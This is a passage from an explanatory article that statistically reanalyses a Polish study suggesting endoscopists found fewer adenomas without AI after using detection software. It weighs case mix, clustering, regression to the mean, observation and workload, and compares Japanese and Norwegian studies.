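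Older men, the exception, have the most adenomas, so a loss of skill should have reduced detections most among them. Together, these four changes and the study's totals imply that ADR fell from about 18% to 11% in patients under 60, but only from about 37% to 34% in older patients. A general loss of skill should lower both rates by broadly similar proportions, but the first fell by about two-fifths and the second by less than a tenth. A change in the mix of under-60s coming for colonoscopy would produce such a pattern. They would have to differ in more than age, because at Ding and Lin's slope, age alone would explain the fall only if the later under-60s were nearly seven years younger on average. The contrast between the age bands is only borderline statistically significant, so chance could also have produced it. A loss of skill could also have affected younger patients more if their adenomas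 are easier to overlook.

An E-value puts a number on how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

The earlier ADR was 1.27 times the later one, which gives an E-value of about 1.86. A trait the researchers didn't adjust for would have to be linked to both the period and the finding of an adenoma by risk ratios of about 1.86 each to produce the whole fall, though one link can be weaker if the other is stronger. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 gives an E-value of about 1.70. Links of about 1.31 would be enough to move the edge of the confidence interval to "no effect".

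Few single traits are that strong. *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* (Brand, Crook and colleagues, 2017) analysed screening and surveillance colonoscopies in about 20,000 Americans aged 50 or over. Unlike the Polish model, its model entered age in single years and included body mass index and general health. The odds of an adenoma were 1.57 times as high in patients with serious illness as in healthy patients, and 1.39 times as high in surveillance patients as in screening patients. The corresponding risk ratios are even smaller, so neither trait could account for the Polish result unless it had become much more or less common between autumn and winter. Brand and colleagues also found that patient traits explained only part of the variation in ADR between doctors.

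Age is linked strongly enough to adenoma detection to explain the fall if the mix of ages also changed enough. Patients aged 60 or over were 2.4 times as likely as younger ones to have an adenoma found. A hidden trait with an equally strong link would have to be almost 60% more common in one period than in the other to explain the whole fall, but only about 11% more common to make the result statistically inconclusive. Added waiting-list patients could exceed the 60% threshold, because by definition there were none in the earlier period and they could make up 42% of the later one. The E-value therefore makes it unlikely that an ordinary drift in case mix caused the whole six-point fall, but it is much weaker evidence against an effect from a sudden change in which patients the centres saw.

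A reasonable guess is that changes in the patients explain one to three of the six points, though the data are consistent with anything from none to all six. Budzyń and colleagues could narrow this range with a new analysis that uses age in single years and the exact date of each colonoscopy. They also offer to share their data and code, subject to approval by the centres and ethics committees. The most useful colonoscopies would be those done without AI after it was introduced but before 1 January, while screening was still running. Many of these will be among the 400 that the researchers left out.

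## Checking for chance, clustering and regression to the mean

Even if the centres had seen the same kinds of patients in both periods, the doctors could have found fewer adenomas in the second period by chance. Budzyń and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0089 for the six-point fall, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 110 tries. But that figure comes from a chi-squared test, which treats the 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. Even on that generous assumption, the p-value would have been above 0.05 if the doctors had found adenomas in ten more of the 648 later patients.

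Johan Hulleman, a researcher at Manchester University, co-wrote the experimental mammography study that the Polish paper cites to support its explanation. But he told Michigan Public (2025) that statistical variation in the patient data might partly explain the drop.

### Why 1,443 colonoscopies are not 1,443 tests

AI arrived four times in this study, once at each centre, and 19 doctors experienced the change, so the colonoscopies are clustered.

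Statisticians often express the cost of clustering as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). With 200 colonoscopies per centre and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 3, so the 200 provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* warns that an ICC this small can raise the false-positive rate by half, and that a trial would rarely be able to detect it.

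That formula is for studies in which some clusters get the treatment and others don't. In the Polish study, the same doctors worked in both periods, so a doctor who is always better than her colleagues doesn't distort the comparison. But doctors and centres may still change by different amounts for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new pathologist at one centre is less likely to classify a small polyp as an adenoma, ADR falls for every doctor there, and examining more patients at that centre won't average out the change.

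It's possible to work out how much variation of this kind would matter. The standard error of the six-point fall, ignoring clustering, is about 2.3 points. If the true changes at the four centres vary with a standard deviation of s points, the standard error becomes roughly

√(2.3² + s²/4)

When s is about 4, the 95% confidence interval reaches zero. Shifts of nearly that size happen without AI. In *The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures*, the combined ADR of 15 doctors fell from 26.1% in the first half of 2012 to 22.9% in the second. It fell slightly the next year and rose in the other three years. Some of that movement was sampling error, so the underlying shifts were probably smaller.

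### The model behind the published interval

Budzyń and colleagues did allow for differences between doctors, using a mixed-effects logistic regression. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds of finding an adenoma = a + b × (after AI) + patient factors + u

The term u is a random intercept, which gives each doctor her own general level of detection. But the model has only one b, which constrains the change in log-odds to be the same for all 19 doctors. The researchers could have relaxed this constraint by adding a random slope, which lets the change after AI differ from doctor to doctor.

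The random intercept made almost no difference to the precision. The standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.123 when calculated from the raw counts with no allowance for clustering, and about 0.126 when calculated from the paper's interval for the unadjusted odds ratio (0.55 to 0.90).

This shortcut can give very misleading results. Thompson, Fielding and colleagues (2017), in *Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis*, simulated trials in which groups of clusters start a treatment at different times. When the treatment effect or the change over time varied between clusters, a model with only a random intercept produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect less than 25% of the time. They then reanalysed a Kenyan trial of deworming and school attendance. The random-intercept model gave an odds ratio of 1.74 (confidence interval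 1.67 to 1.81), but letting the treatment effect vary between schools reduced it to 1.25 (0.96 to 1.62). According to *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster‐level summaries within periods*, statisticians now consider the random-intercept model unsuitable for general use in such trials.

The Polish interval is unlikely to be that far off. Thompson and colleagues simulated schools with about a thousand observations each per year, so sampling error was tiny and any variation between schools mattered greatly. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 unaided colonoscopies each before AI and 34 after it, so the standard error of a typical doctor's change is about 10 points. If the doctors' true changes also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the overall fall would be only about 12% wider and would still exclude zero. That standard deviation would have to be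 about 9 points for the interval to reach zero, or somewhat less because the doctors' caseloads were unequal.

Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, give an example with a similarly mild effect, using a simulated trial of 3,065 patients at 12 hospitals. Allowing the treatment effect to vary between hospitals left the odds ratio at 0.86 and raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.05.

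Variation between doctors is still worth modelling. *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?* covered 1,769 procedures at one centre and found an overall decline in adenoma detection as trainees gained experience. In a random-slope model, the change differed markedly between individuals and followed no common U-shaped path. Experienced doctors are probably steadier than trainees, but there is no reason to assume they all change by the same amount.

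A bigger omission from the adjusted model is the centre, which the researchers dropped because average ADR didn't differ significantly between centres. That test doesn't show whether the centres changed by different amounts. Without the centre, the model treats two doctors at the same clinic as if they shared nothing beyond the average change. Adding a random slope for centre wouldn't solve this, because there were only four centres and Sidebotham and Jones advise having at least five groups to estimate variation between them reliably.

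### Four centres, four changes

A simpler approach is to calculate one change for each centre and treat the four changes as the data. The paper gives each centre's count before AI and its total for both periods, so subtracting the first from the second gives the later count.

| Centre | Before AI | After, AI off | Change in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 | −17.4 to 0.6 |
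| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 | −10.3 to 8.7 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 | −21.4 to −2.8 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 | −11.9 to 4.2 |

The changes at the four centres average −6.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The standard error is 5.0/√4, or 2.5, so t is −6.3/2.5, or about −2.5. With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from −14.2 to 1.6 points.

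The p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.09 when we count centres instead of colonoscopies, but it wouldn't be fair to treat 0.09 as the correct value.

A test on four numbers has very little power. To reach the usual threshold, t has to go beyond 3.18, and eight centres with the same average and spread would have given a p-value of about 0.01. The changes also vary hardly more than they would by chance, since sampling error alone would have given a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the true change had been the same at every centre, and the observed figure was 5.0. If the true change was the same everywhere, the published p-value is about right. But four centres are too few to establish that, so the strength of the evidence against chance lies somewhere between what the published p-value and the p-value from the four-centre test indicate.

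The result also depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, ADR fell from 24.7% (147 of 596) to 20.2% (92 of 456), a drop of 4.5 points with an interval from −9.5 to 0.6. Removing the most extreme centre after seeing the results is not a neutral test, and removing Centre 2 instead would increase the drop to 8.0 points. Still, the finding needs repeating elsewhere because it loses statistical significance without Centre 3.

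Counting how many doctors got worse gives a similarly mixed result. Budzyń and colleagues report that most of the doctors had a lower ADR after AI arrived and that only four had a higher one. Their chart of individual changes leaves out four doctors who did fewer than ten colonoscopies in one of the periods. If the four who improved are among the 15 on the chart and the other 11 all declined, a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the four are out of all 19 doctors and the other 15 declined, the p-value is about 0.02.

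None of these calculations can detect a change that affected every centre at once, as the suspension of screening did. Such changes can be large. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* followed endoscopists who examined people with positive stool tests, to see whether a training session helped. The ADR of the untrained comparison group fell from 68.8% in 2015 to 57.1% in 2018, and the trained group's rate also ended below its starting point. A before-and-after study of anything introduced in 2016 could have made it look like the cause of that decline.

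### The gap between female and male doctors

The largest contrast in the Polish paper is between the five female endoscopists and the 14 male ones. The women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% (78 of 208) to 22.4% (39 of 174), a change of −15.1 points (interval −24.1 to −6.0). The men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change of −2.9 points (interval −8.0 to 2.3). At their earlier rate, the women would have found an adenoma in about 26 more patients, about two-thirds of the whole study's shortfall.

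The results do not establish that AI harms women's skills more than men's. Directly comparing the change among women with the change among men gives a p-value of about 0.02 if every colonoscopy counts as independent. But the researchers also split the results by centre, specialty, reason for referral, and patients' age and sex. Sidebotham and Jones note that 20 tests with no real effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. By the same reasoning, five tests have a 23% chance.

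Five doctors is also a very small group, so one or two women with unusually high ADRs that autumn could account for much of the contrast. Both sexes had an ADR of 22.4% afterwards, so the difference lies entirely in the earlier period. The paper doesn't report where the women worked. If several of them were at Centre 3, the large fall among women and the large fall at that centre partly reflect the same doctors' results. Budzyń and colleagues don't explain the contrast but call for more research on it.

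Some of the printed subgroup intervals are misleading because of what look like typing errors, though these don't affect the main result. An ordinary 95% interval for a difference between two percentages is centred on the estimate, so a reader can spot many misprints without the raw data. For the three surgeons, the paper gives a fall of 8.3 points and an interval from −18.9 to −2.4, which would be statistically significant. Recalculating from the counts, 27 of 124 before and 10 of 74 after, gives −18.9 to 2.4, so the fall was not significant. At Centre 3, the printed upper limit is 2.8 but the counts give −2.8, so the fall there was significant taken alone. The interval for male patients aged 60 or over would fit its estimate if the upper limit were 13.0 instead of 3.0.

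### How regression to the mean works

An unusually high ADR usually reflects some skill and some luck. The skill remains at the next measurement, but the luck probably doesn't. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, gives the standard formula for estimating someone's true score from an observed one. If nothing real has changed, it also gives the result to expect from a second test:

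expected retest = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. The best prediction of a person's retest score is their first score if reliability is 1, because luck plays no part, and the group average if reliability is 0, because the first score contains no information about the person.

Take a doctor who finds an adenoma in 16 of 40 patients, an ADR of 40%, when the average among her colleagues is 28%. The standard error for an average doctor with 40 patients is √(0.28 × 0.72/40), or about 7 points. To calculate the reliability, we also need to know how much doctors truly differ. In *High quality colonoscopy*, the middle half of 48 endoscopists had ADRs between 28.8% and 38.1%, with a median of 104 procedures each. After subtracting sampling error, that suggests a true standard deviation of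 about 5 points. The reliability is then

5²/(5² + 7²) = 0.34

and her expected retest is 28 + 0.34 × (40 − 28), or about 32%. She would probably appear to lose eight points without any change in her skill. If her 40% came from 400 patients, the reliability would be about 0.83 and her expected retest 38%.

Each Polish doctor had about as many patients as the doctor in the first example, so the changes for individual doctors mean very little.

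### What regression to the mean can explain in Poland

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest ADR before AI and the largest falls in it afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, and they also suggest that centres with a lower ADR had less room to decline.

Chance differences in which patients had adenomas explain only a small part of this pattern, because each centre's starting rate came from about 200 colonoscopies. Those rates had a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a typical standard error of 3.2, which implies a reliability of about 0.85. Centre 3 started at 39.7% and would be expected to score about 38% if measured again, which accounts for less than two of the 12 points it lost. Regression could explain more if Centre 3 had also had a temporary run of higher-risk patients that autumn. Its lead over the four-centre average did shrink by half,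 from 11.3 points to 5.5.

A real loss of skill could produce a similar pattern. If AI had cut every centre's ADR by about a fifth, Centre 3 would have lost 8.4 percentage points and Centre 2 only 4.6.

Researchers usually separate these explanations by looking at places that didn't get the change. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes a trial in which a hospital's starting level strongly predicted how much it improved after getting an emergency team. The control hospitals showed a different pattern, so regression to the mean was unlikely to be the cause. The Polish study has no control centres, so researchers can't make this comparison.

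Regression to the mean explains the average fall less well. High scorers tend to fall and low scorers tend to rise, and across a whole group these movements cancel out, so the average stays about the same. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) shows both movements in chronically ill members of a health plan, during two years with no programme to manage their diseases. The average yearly cost of the costliest fifth fell from $20,000–27,000, depending on the disease, to $7,000–10,000, while that of the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to $4,700–8,000. If regression alone explained the results in Poland, Centres 2 and 4, which started below the average, should have risen by about a point each, but both fell.

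The average itself can regress if someone chooses the group or the starting period because its results are extreme. An American programme selects hospitals this way, penalising those with excess readmissions. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* attributes between 35% and 48% of the improvement at those hospitals to regression to the mean.

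Nothing in the Polish paper suggests that the researchers chose the four centres for their high detection rates, and the arrival of AI fixed the dates of the comparison. But the researchers began collecting the data only after both periods had ended, so someone could have noticed a fall and then decided to study it. That would have made a study more likely if detection rates happened to be high by chance in the autumn before AI arrived. There is no evidence of this, and Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Michigan Public that the team was "quite surprised" by the result.

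Linden recommends averaging several earlier measurements instead of using one, which the centres' older records might allow. If the same doctors' ADR on similar patients was also about 28% in the spring and summer of 2021, the autumn rate was not unusually high. If it was nearer 25%, more than half of the six-point fall would be a return to their usual rate.

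## Checking for observation, workload and reduced effort

Even with the same patients and no random variation, an endoscopist's ADR can change with how long and how carefully she looks. Several things that affect this changed at the Polish centres at about the time they introduced AI. Most of them could have made skill appear to decline when it hadn't, but observation would more likely have hidden a real decline.

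### Being watched

The colonoscopies done after AI was introduced took place during a trial, and the earlier ones took place before it. Being watched should therefore have raised the later ADR (the Hawthorne effect). If it added three percentage points, for example, the underlying fall was nine points instead of the observed six.

The effect of being observed can be large. In *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*, Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016) had nurses at a Swiss hospital secretly time seven experienced gastroenterologists as they withdrew the colonoscope, then told the doctors about the timing. In examinations where the doctors removed nothing, the median withdrawal time rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, and overall ADR rose from 21.4% to 36.0%. But this is also a before-and-after study with no control group.

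*Measuring the observer (Hawthorne) effect on adenoma detection rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) studied four doctors in Montreal. ADR was 28.3% in ordinary examinations in 2020 and 39.4% in 2021, when a research assistant observed and filmed the examinations. Only one doctor's rate rose by a statistically significant amount. The paper also cites two pooled analyses that suggest a smaller effect. In one, which covered five randomised trials, a second observer raised ADR from 29.5% to 33.9%, perhaps partly by spotting polyps the doctor had missed. In the other, which covered 14 studies of colonoscopies with a trainee present, ADR was no different.

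Awareness of being studied probably had little effect in Poland. The trial was about screening patients, the software switched on and off automatically, and the researchers collected the diagnostic records only afterwards. Nothing suggests that anyone watched or timed the procedures in person. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* says that awareness of a study probably matters less in the Netherlands, where endoscopists already risk losing their accreditation if they miss quality targets.

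Observation could have caused the fall only if the doctors felt more closely watched before the trial than during it, which is possible. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, dates the project's first reporting period from 1 June 2021, three months before the baseline colonoscopies began. The first participant joined that November in Radom, which has one of the four centres, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. Doctors who knew that a study of detection was coming may have taken extra care in the autumn. The suspension of screening could then have removed most of the trial's patients in January, so that the doctors no longer felt they were in a trial. But there is no evidence of what the doctors knew or felt, so observation more likely hid part of a decline.

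### Workload and hurry

Osmani also told the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired, because there were almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period. That would lower ADR on all the later days, with or without AI.

The counts don't establish that the workload grew, though. They cover only diagnostic colonoscopies that met the study's criteria, and the suspension of screening freed the time for the additional ones, so the doctors may have done no more examinations in total than before. The Polish counts probably also miss much of the doctors' work. Even with the 400 colonoscopies that the researchers left out, the later period comes to only about seven per doctor per week. Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) describes 126 Californian gastroenterologists who did a median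 of six procedures a day.

Research on tiredness is mixed. The Californian doctors were no less likely to find adenomas after doing more procedures that day. But in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*, Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in 86,624 colonoscopies. *Negative Effects of Endoscopists' Fatigue on Colonoscopy Quality on 34,022 Screening Colonoscopies* also reports a lower adenoma detection rate in the afternoon.

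*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* may have the most relevant data, from 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Without AI, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, it fell from 49.9% in the first three to 39.9% in later ones. If Polish doctors tire in the same way, longer lists of procedures could help explain their poor results on AI days, but not the fall in their unaided ADR.

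All these studies compare times of day or days of the week, so they don't show what happens when a clinic shortens every appointment. To find that out, we would need withdrawal times, which the Polish study lacks. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* covers 31,780 colonoscopies at seven units. Each additional minute of withdrawal was associated with higher odds of finding an adenoma, and the gain per minute was greatest at about eight minutes. If the Polish doctors became a minute or two faster that winter, that alone probably reduced the number of adenomas they found, but we still wouldn't know whether a full schedule or a habit of relying on AI had made them hurry.

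### Winter and COVID-19

The Polish study compares autumn with winter, but the paper doesn't discuss season. Adenomas take years to grow, so people in general are about as likely to have one in October as in February. Season can therefore affect the adenoma detection rate only by changing which patients come or how the doctors work.

The paper doesn't mention COVID-19 either. A wave of infections in Poland peaked around the beginning of December 2021, and a larger Omicron wave peaked around the end of January 2022. The pandemic therefore affected both periods, and it's hard to say which way it would have pushed the result. If older people stayed away in January, ADR would have fallen. If people with minor bowel complaints stayed away, it would probably have risen, because few of them have adenomas. Staff absences could have led to hurried examinations. The centres could check whether ADR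 usually dips in winter by comparing the same months in earlier years, preferably from before the pandemic.

### What the doctors and researchers knew

Doctors could see whether the software was running, so their opinion of it could have affected their work. On AI-off days, an enthusiast might have seen the conditions as inferior and made less effort, which would lower ADR, while a sceptic might have raised it by trying to prove that she didn't need the help. The paper has no data on the doctors' attitudes.

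The two researchers who collected the data, Krzysztof Budzyń and Paweł Kołodziej, each worked at one of the four centres. The paper doesn't say that anyone hid the examination dates from them. They could do little to influence whether a growth counted as an adenoma, since that depends on a laboratory report. But they may have had to judge which patients to exclude, for instance because of a known growth. If they expected a fall, such small decisions could have exaggerated it. A second person could check this by applying the exclusions again without seeing the dates.

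### A loss of skill or a drop in effort

Even if these explanations don't account for the whole fall, and using AI did make the doctors find fewer adenomas without it, they may have kept all their skill and used it less carefully. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk partly blames over-reliance on AI, which could have reduced either the doctors' skill or their care.

The Swiss and Canadian observation studies suggest that doctors' ADR can change by more than six points without any change in skill. A 2026 trial with 18 endoscopists, described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, suggests the same. An eye tracker followed the doctors' gaze during withdrawal, and the system prompted them to look at the edges of the screen. ADR was 53.3% with this guidance and 39.2% without it, although the doctors spent about the same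 time looking. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly differed in this trial or in the Montreal observation study, which matches the pattern in Poland.

The doctors may also have practised without AI about as often as before, which is a further reason to doubt that they lost skill. If AI was off for nearly half of the 400 colonoscopies that the researchers left out, the doctors did about 840 without it in the later period, slightly more than in the earlier one. Disuse would then be a poor explanation for the fall in detection.

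Two early experiments on how people search are often cited to support the effort explanation. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people wearing eye-tracking glasses watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. About half of them were experienced. They saw each video once with detection software and once without it, three weeks apart. With the software, the median distance their eyes travelled fell by about 6%, from 249 to 233 cm, and by about 11% in the videos with no polyp. They also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

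Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that endoscopists who use AI wait for its cues instead of searching systematically. A 6% reduction is weak evidence for that, especially since the participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the software. They were also watching recordings and couldn't steer the camera. A Radboud University Medical Center study, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, finished in November 2024 and should be more realistic, because endoscopists wore the glasses during live colonoscopies.

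The other experiment, *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019), tested whether people search mammograms less thoroughly when they know that a computer will check the image afterwards. Fifty-two non-experts looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 100 synthetic images. In one condition, participants searched each image unaided and then again with the computer's prompts. Before the prompts appeared, they covered less of the image than they did when no prompts were coming.

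But the participants were not significantly worse at finding the targets that the computer failed to mark. Budzyń and colleagues cite a later report of this experiment as evidence that physicians' detection "decreased significantly when AI support was expected". The participants weren't physicians, and the significant decrease was in how much of the image they searched. The experiment therefore supports the Polish explanation less strongly than Budzyń and colleagues suggest.

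Neither experiment shows that people keep searching more narrowly once the help is gone. Troya and colleagues found no sign of a carry-over in reaction times after three weeks, but their participants had used the software for only one session.

The Polish data don't show the gains outside ADR that should have followed if the doctors' attention had moved to other parts of the job, as van de Sande and colleagues think. The doctors found advanced adenomas at the same rate as before, and incomplete examinations rose from four to eight. Nobody measured how well they exposed the lining, so a shift in attention remains possible, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the study shows it "is already happening".

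### How to tell them apart

Researchers could distinguish a loss of skill from a drop in effort with the following tests, all done with the AI off.

| Test | Result if doctors lost skill | Result if doctors made less effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded colonoscopies with known polyps, before and after a period of using AI | Scores fall | Scores hold up, because people concentrate during a test |
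| An observer, or a reward for finding adenomas | Doctors who used AI still do worse than those who never did | The two groups do equally well |
| No AI at all for several weeks | ADR recovers slowly, with practice | ADR recovers within days |

Recorded examinations have the advantage of keeping the patients the same. They need to be difficult, because people who already find 16 of 17 polyps have little room to improve, and a small loss of skill might not show. Recordings also can't test how well a doctor steers the camera.

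A test that offers doctors a reward needs a comparison group to be informative, because almost anyone might do better for a reward. Suppose a reward raises ADR from 28% to 34% among doctors who have never used AI. If doctors who have used AI improve from 22% to 34%, they had only been trying less hard. If they improve only to 28%, the six-point gap remains, which suggests that they lost skill.

Recovery within days would be hard to see in a study as small as the Polish one. The four centres did about 130 eligible colonoscopies a week in the later period, so the margin of error for one week's ADR would be more than seven percentage points either way. It would be easier to start with the existing data. The days with AI were chosen at random, so the researchers could compare AI-off days that followed an AI day with those that followed another AI-off day. A lower ADR just after AI days would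 suggest a short-lived drop in effort. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a lasting habit and a loss of skill would both produce that result.

The remedy depends on whether doctors have lost skill or are making less effort. Doctors who have lost a skill need to practise it, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. Doctors who are making less effort may need only feedback or a reminder. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the drawbacks of detection software made them rely on it less while they kept its benefits. Kunar also co-wrote the Polish study, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this kind of psychological nudge in their reply to critics. Scheduling more work without AI seems less promising for the doctors in that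 study, who were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it when their unaided ADR fell.

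## Colonoscopy studies that point the other way

If detection software weakens doctors' unaided work, unaided detection should also fall at other hospitals that use it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that it did not fall over three years at hospitals in Japan.

### The Japanese study

The study ran at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, an earlier conference abstract by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), lists their hospital as Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital. The centre put detection software in half its endoscopy rooms and split patients evenly between rooms with and without it. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

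The researchers excluded 13,245 of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy, for reasons including inflammatory bowel disease, known polyps, earlier bowel surgery, emergencies, incomplete examinations and examination by a novice. They then used propensity score matching, which uses traits such as age to estimate each patient's probability of getting the software and pairs patients with similar probabilities. This left 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with the software. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did them.

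The researchers divided the doctors by their ADR before the software arrived, calling those at 25% or above high detectors and the rest low detectors. Both groups improved when they used the software. Without it, the high detectors' learning curves rose, while the low detectors' did not change significantly.

### How cumulative summation works

These curves come from cumulative summation (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of a doctor's results against a target. Suppose the target ADR is 25%. Each colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one in which she finds none subtracts 0.25. Eight invented patients might give this:

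| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adenoma found | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running total | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Over many patients, the total rises if the doctor's ADR is above the target, stays level if it equals the target and falls if it is below. At an ADR of 20%, the total falls by about five for every 100 patients. A loss of skill appears as a downward bend at about the time the loss starts, so researchers don't have to choose two periods to compare.

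Only a steepening line shows that a doctor is improving. If her ADR stays at 35%, her line will still climb by ten per 100 patients. The Japanese abstract is ambiguous about whether high detectors improved, since it says they had "accelerated learning curves, indicating they maintained a higher ADR". The safer reading is that they didn't get worse.

The line's shape also depends on the choice of target. If the target is the doctors' average during the study, a drop in performance that begins in the first weeks and persists leaves the line almost level. If the target comes from the period before the software, the same drop would make the line fall steadily.

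The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(n × 0.25 × 0.75) after n patients. The 53 doctors averaged only 44 unaided colonoscopies each in the analysis, over three years. For a doctor with 44 patients, the standard deviation is about 2.9, while a six-point loss of ADR would lower the total by only 2.6. The method therefore needs many patients, although the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it independent of sample size. For all 2,356 unaided colonoscopies together, a six-point loss would lower the total by 141, and the standard deviation is only 21. A large, lasting loss across the whole group should therefore have been obvious if the target was based on results from before the software was introduced.

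### Checking the Japanese result

The matching makes patients examined with the software resemble those examined without it, but a test for deskilling has to compare early unaided patients with later ones, so the matching doesn't solve the problem that weakens the Polish study. If the centre's patients became older between 2021 and 2023, that would have raised ADR and could have hidden a loss of skill. The exclusions add uncertainty because they left only a quarter of the original patients, and the make-up of that quarter could have changed over three years.

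The rooms without software aren't a concurrent control either, since the same doctors used AI next door. Pedersen and colleagues criticise the study for lacking such a control, because doctors may improve or decline over three years regardless of the software they use, so gains from practice could hide a loss caused by AI.

Because these doctors were grouped by their past ADR, regression to the mean should lower the high detectors' rates and raise the low detectors'. The high detectors' good results are therefore more reassuring than they look, while an unchanged ADR among low detectors could hide a loss. Suppose doctors average 25%, their true rates have a standard deviation of five points, and each one's earlier ADR comes from 100 patients. A doctor who scored 18% should then score about 21% the next time, so staying at 18% would be a hidden loss of about three points.

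The editorial also points out that the research team included developers of detection software. Developers have an obvious interest in a reassuring result, and doctors who work with them may be keener than most to find polyps, though the developers' involvement is not evidence of error.

### The dispute over advanced growths

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a February 2026 letter to the journal, Henry and East pointed out a different pattern in the Japanese data. Larger adenomas, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (very abnormal cells) and invasive cancers all had significantly higher detection rates without the software. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

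The Japanese researchers said in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had not accounted for. The reply gives both counts and percentages, which are inconsistent if the percentages are shares of patients.

| Growth | Without software | With software | Published percentages | Recalculated per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
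| High-grade adenoma | 79 | 72 | 4.6% and 3.0% | 3.4% and 3.1% |
| Invasive cancer | 31 | 16 | 1.8% and 0.7% | 1.3% and 0.7% |

The published percentages and p-values would both fit if the percentages were shares of all the growths found, with about 1,700 growths in the group without the software and 2,300 to 2,400 in the group with it. Software that finds many more tiny polyps will lower the share of growths that are dangerous, even if doctors find as many dangerous ones as before.

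In a per-patient count, the difference in high-grade adenomas could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.6). The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with a p-value of about 0.03 instead of the published 0.001. But these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and it is difficult to see how a box drawn around a small polyp would make a doctor overlook a growth that large. A difference between the patients is a more likely explanation, which would mean the matching didn't fully work. The share of patients with any advanced growth did not differ significantly (4.7% without the software and 4.1% with it).

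Learning from the software, the reply's other suggestion, doesn't explain why doctors found more without it. The same doctors worked in rooms with and without the software, so anything they had learned should have helped them in both. And if the software distracted doctors while it was running, that would not be deskilling.

### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues measured what happened after doctors stopped using the software. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies in three phases: before the software was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger by eye.

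For the experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). By a simple calculation, the share fell by 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. About half a point of that fall could come from a change in the reasons for referral, since the last phase had fewer surveillance patients.

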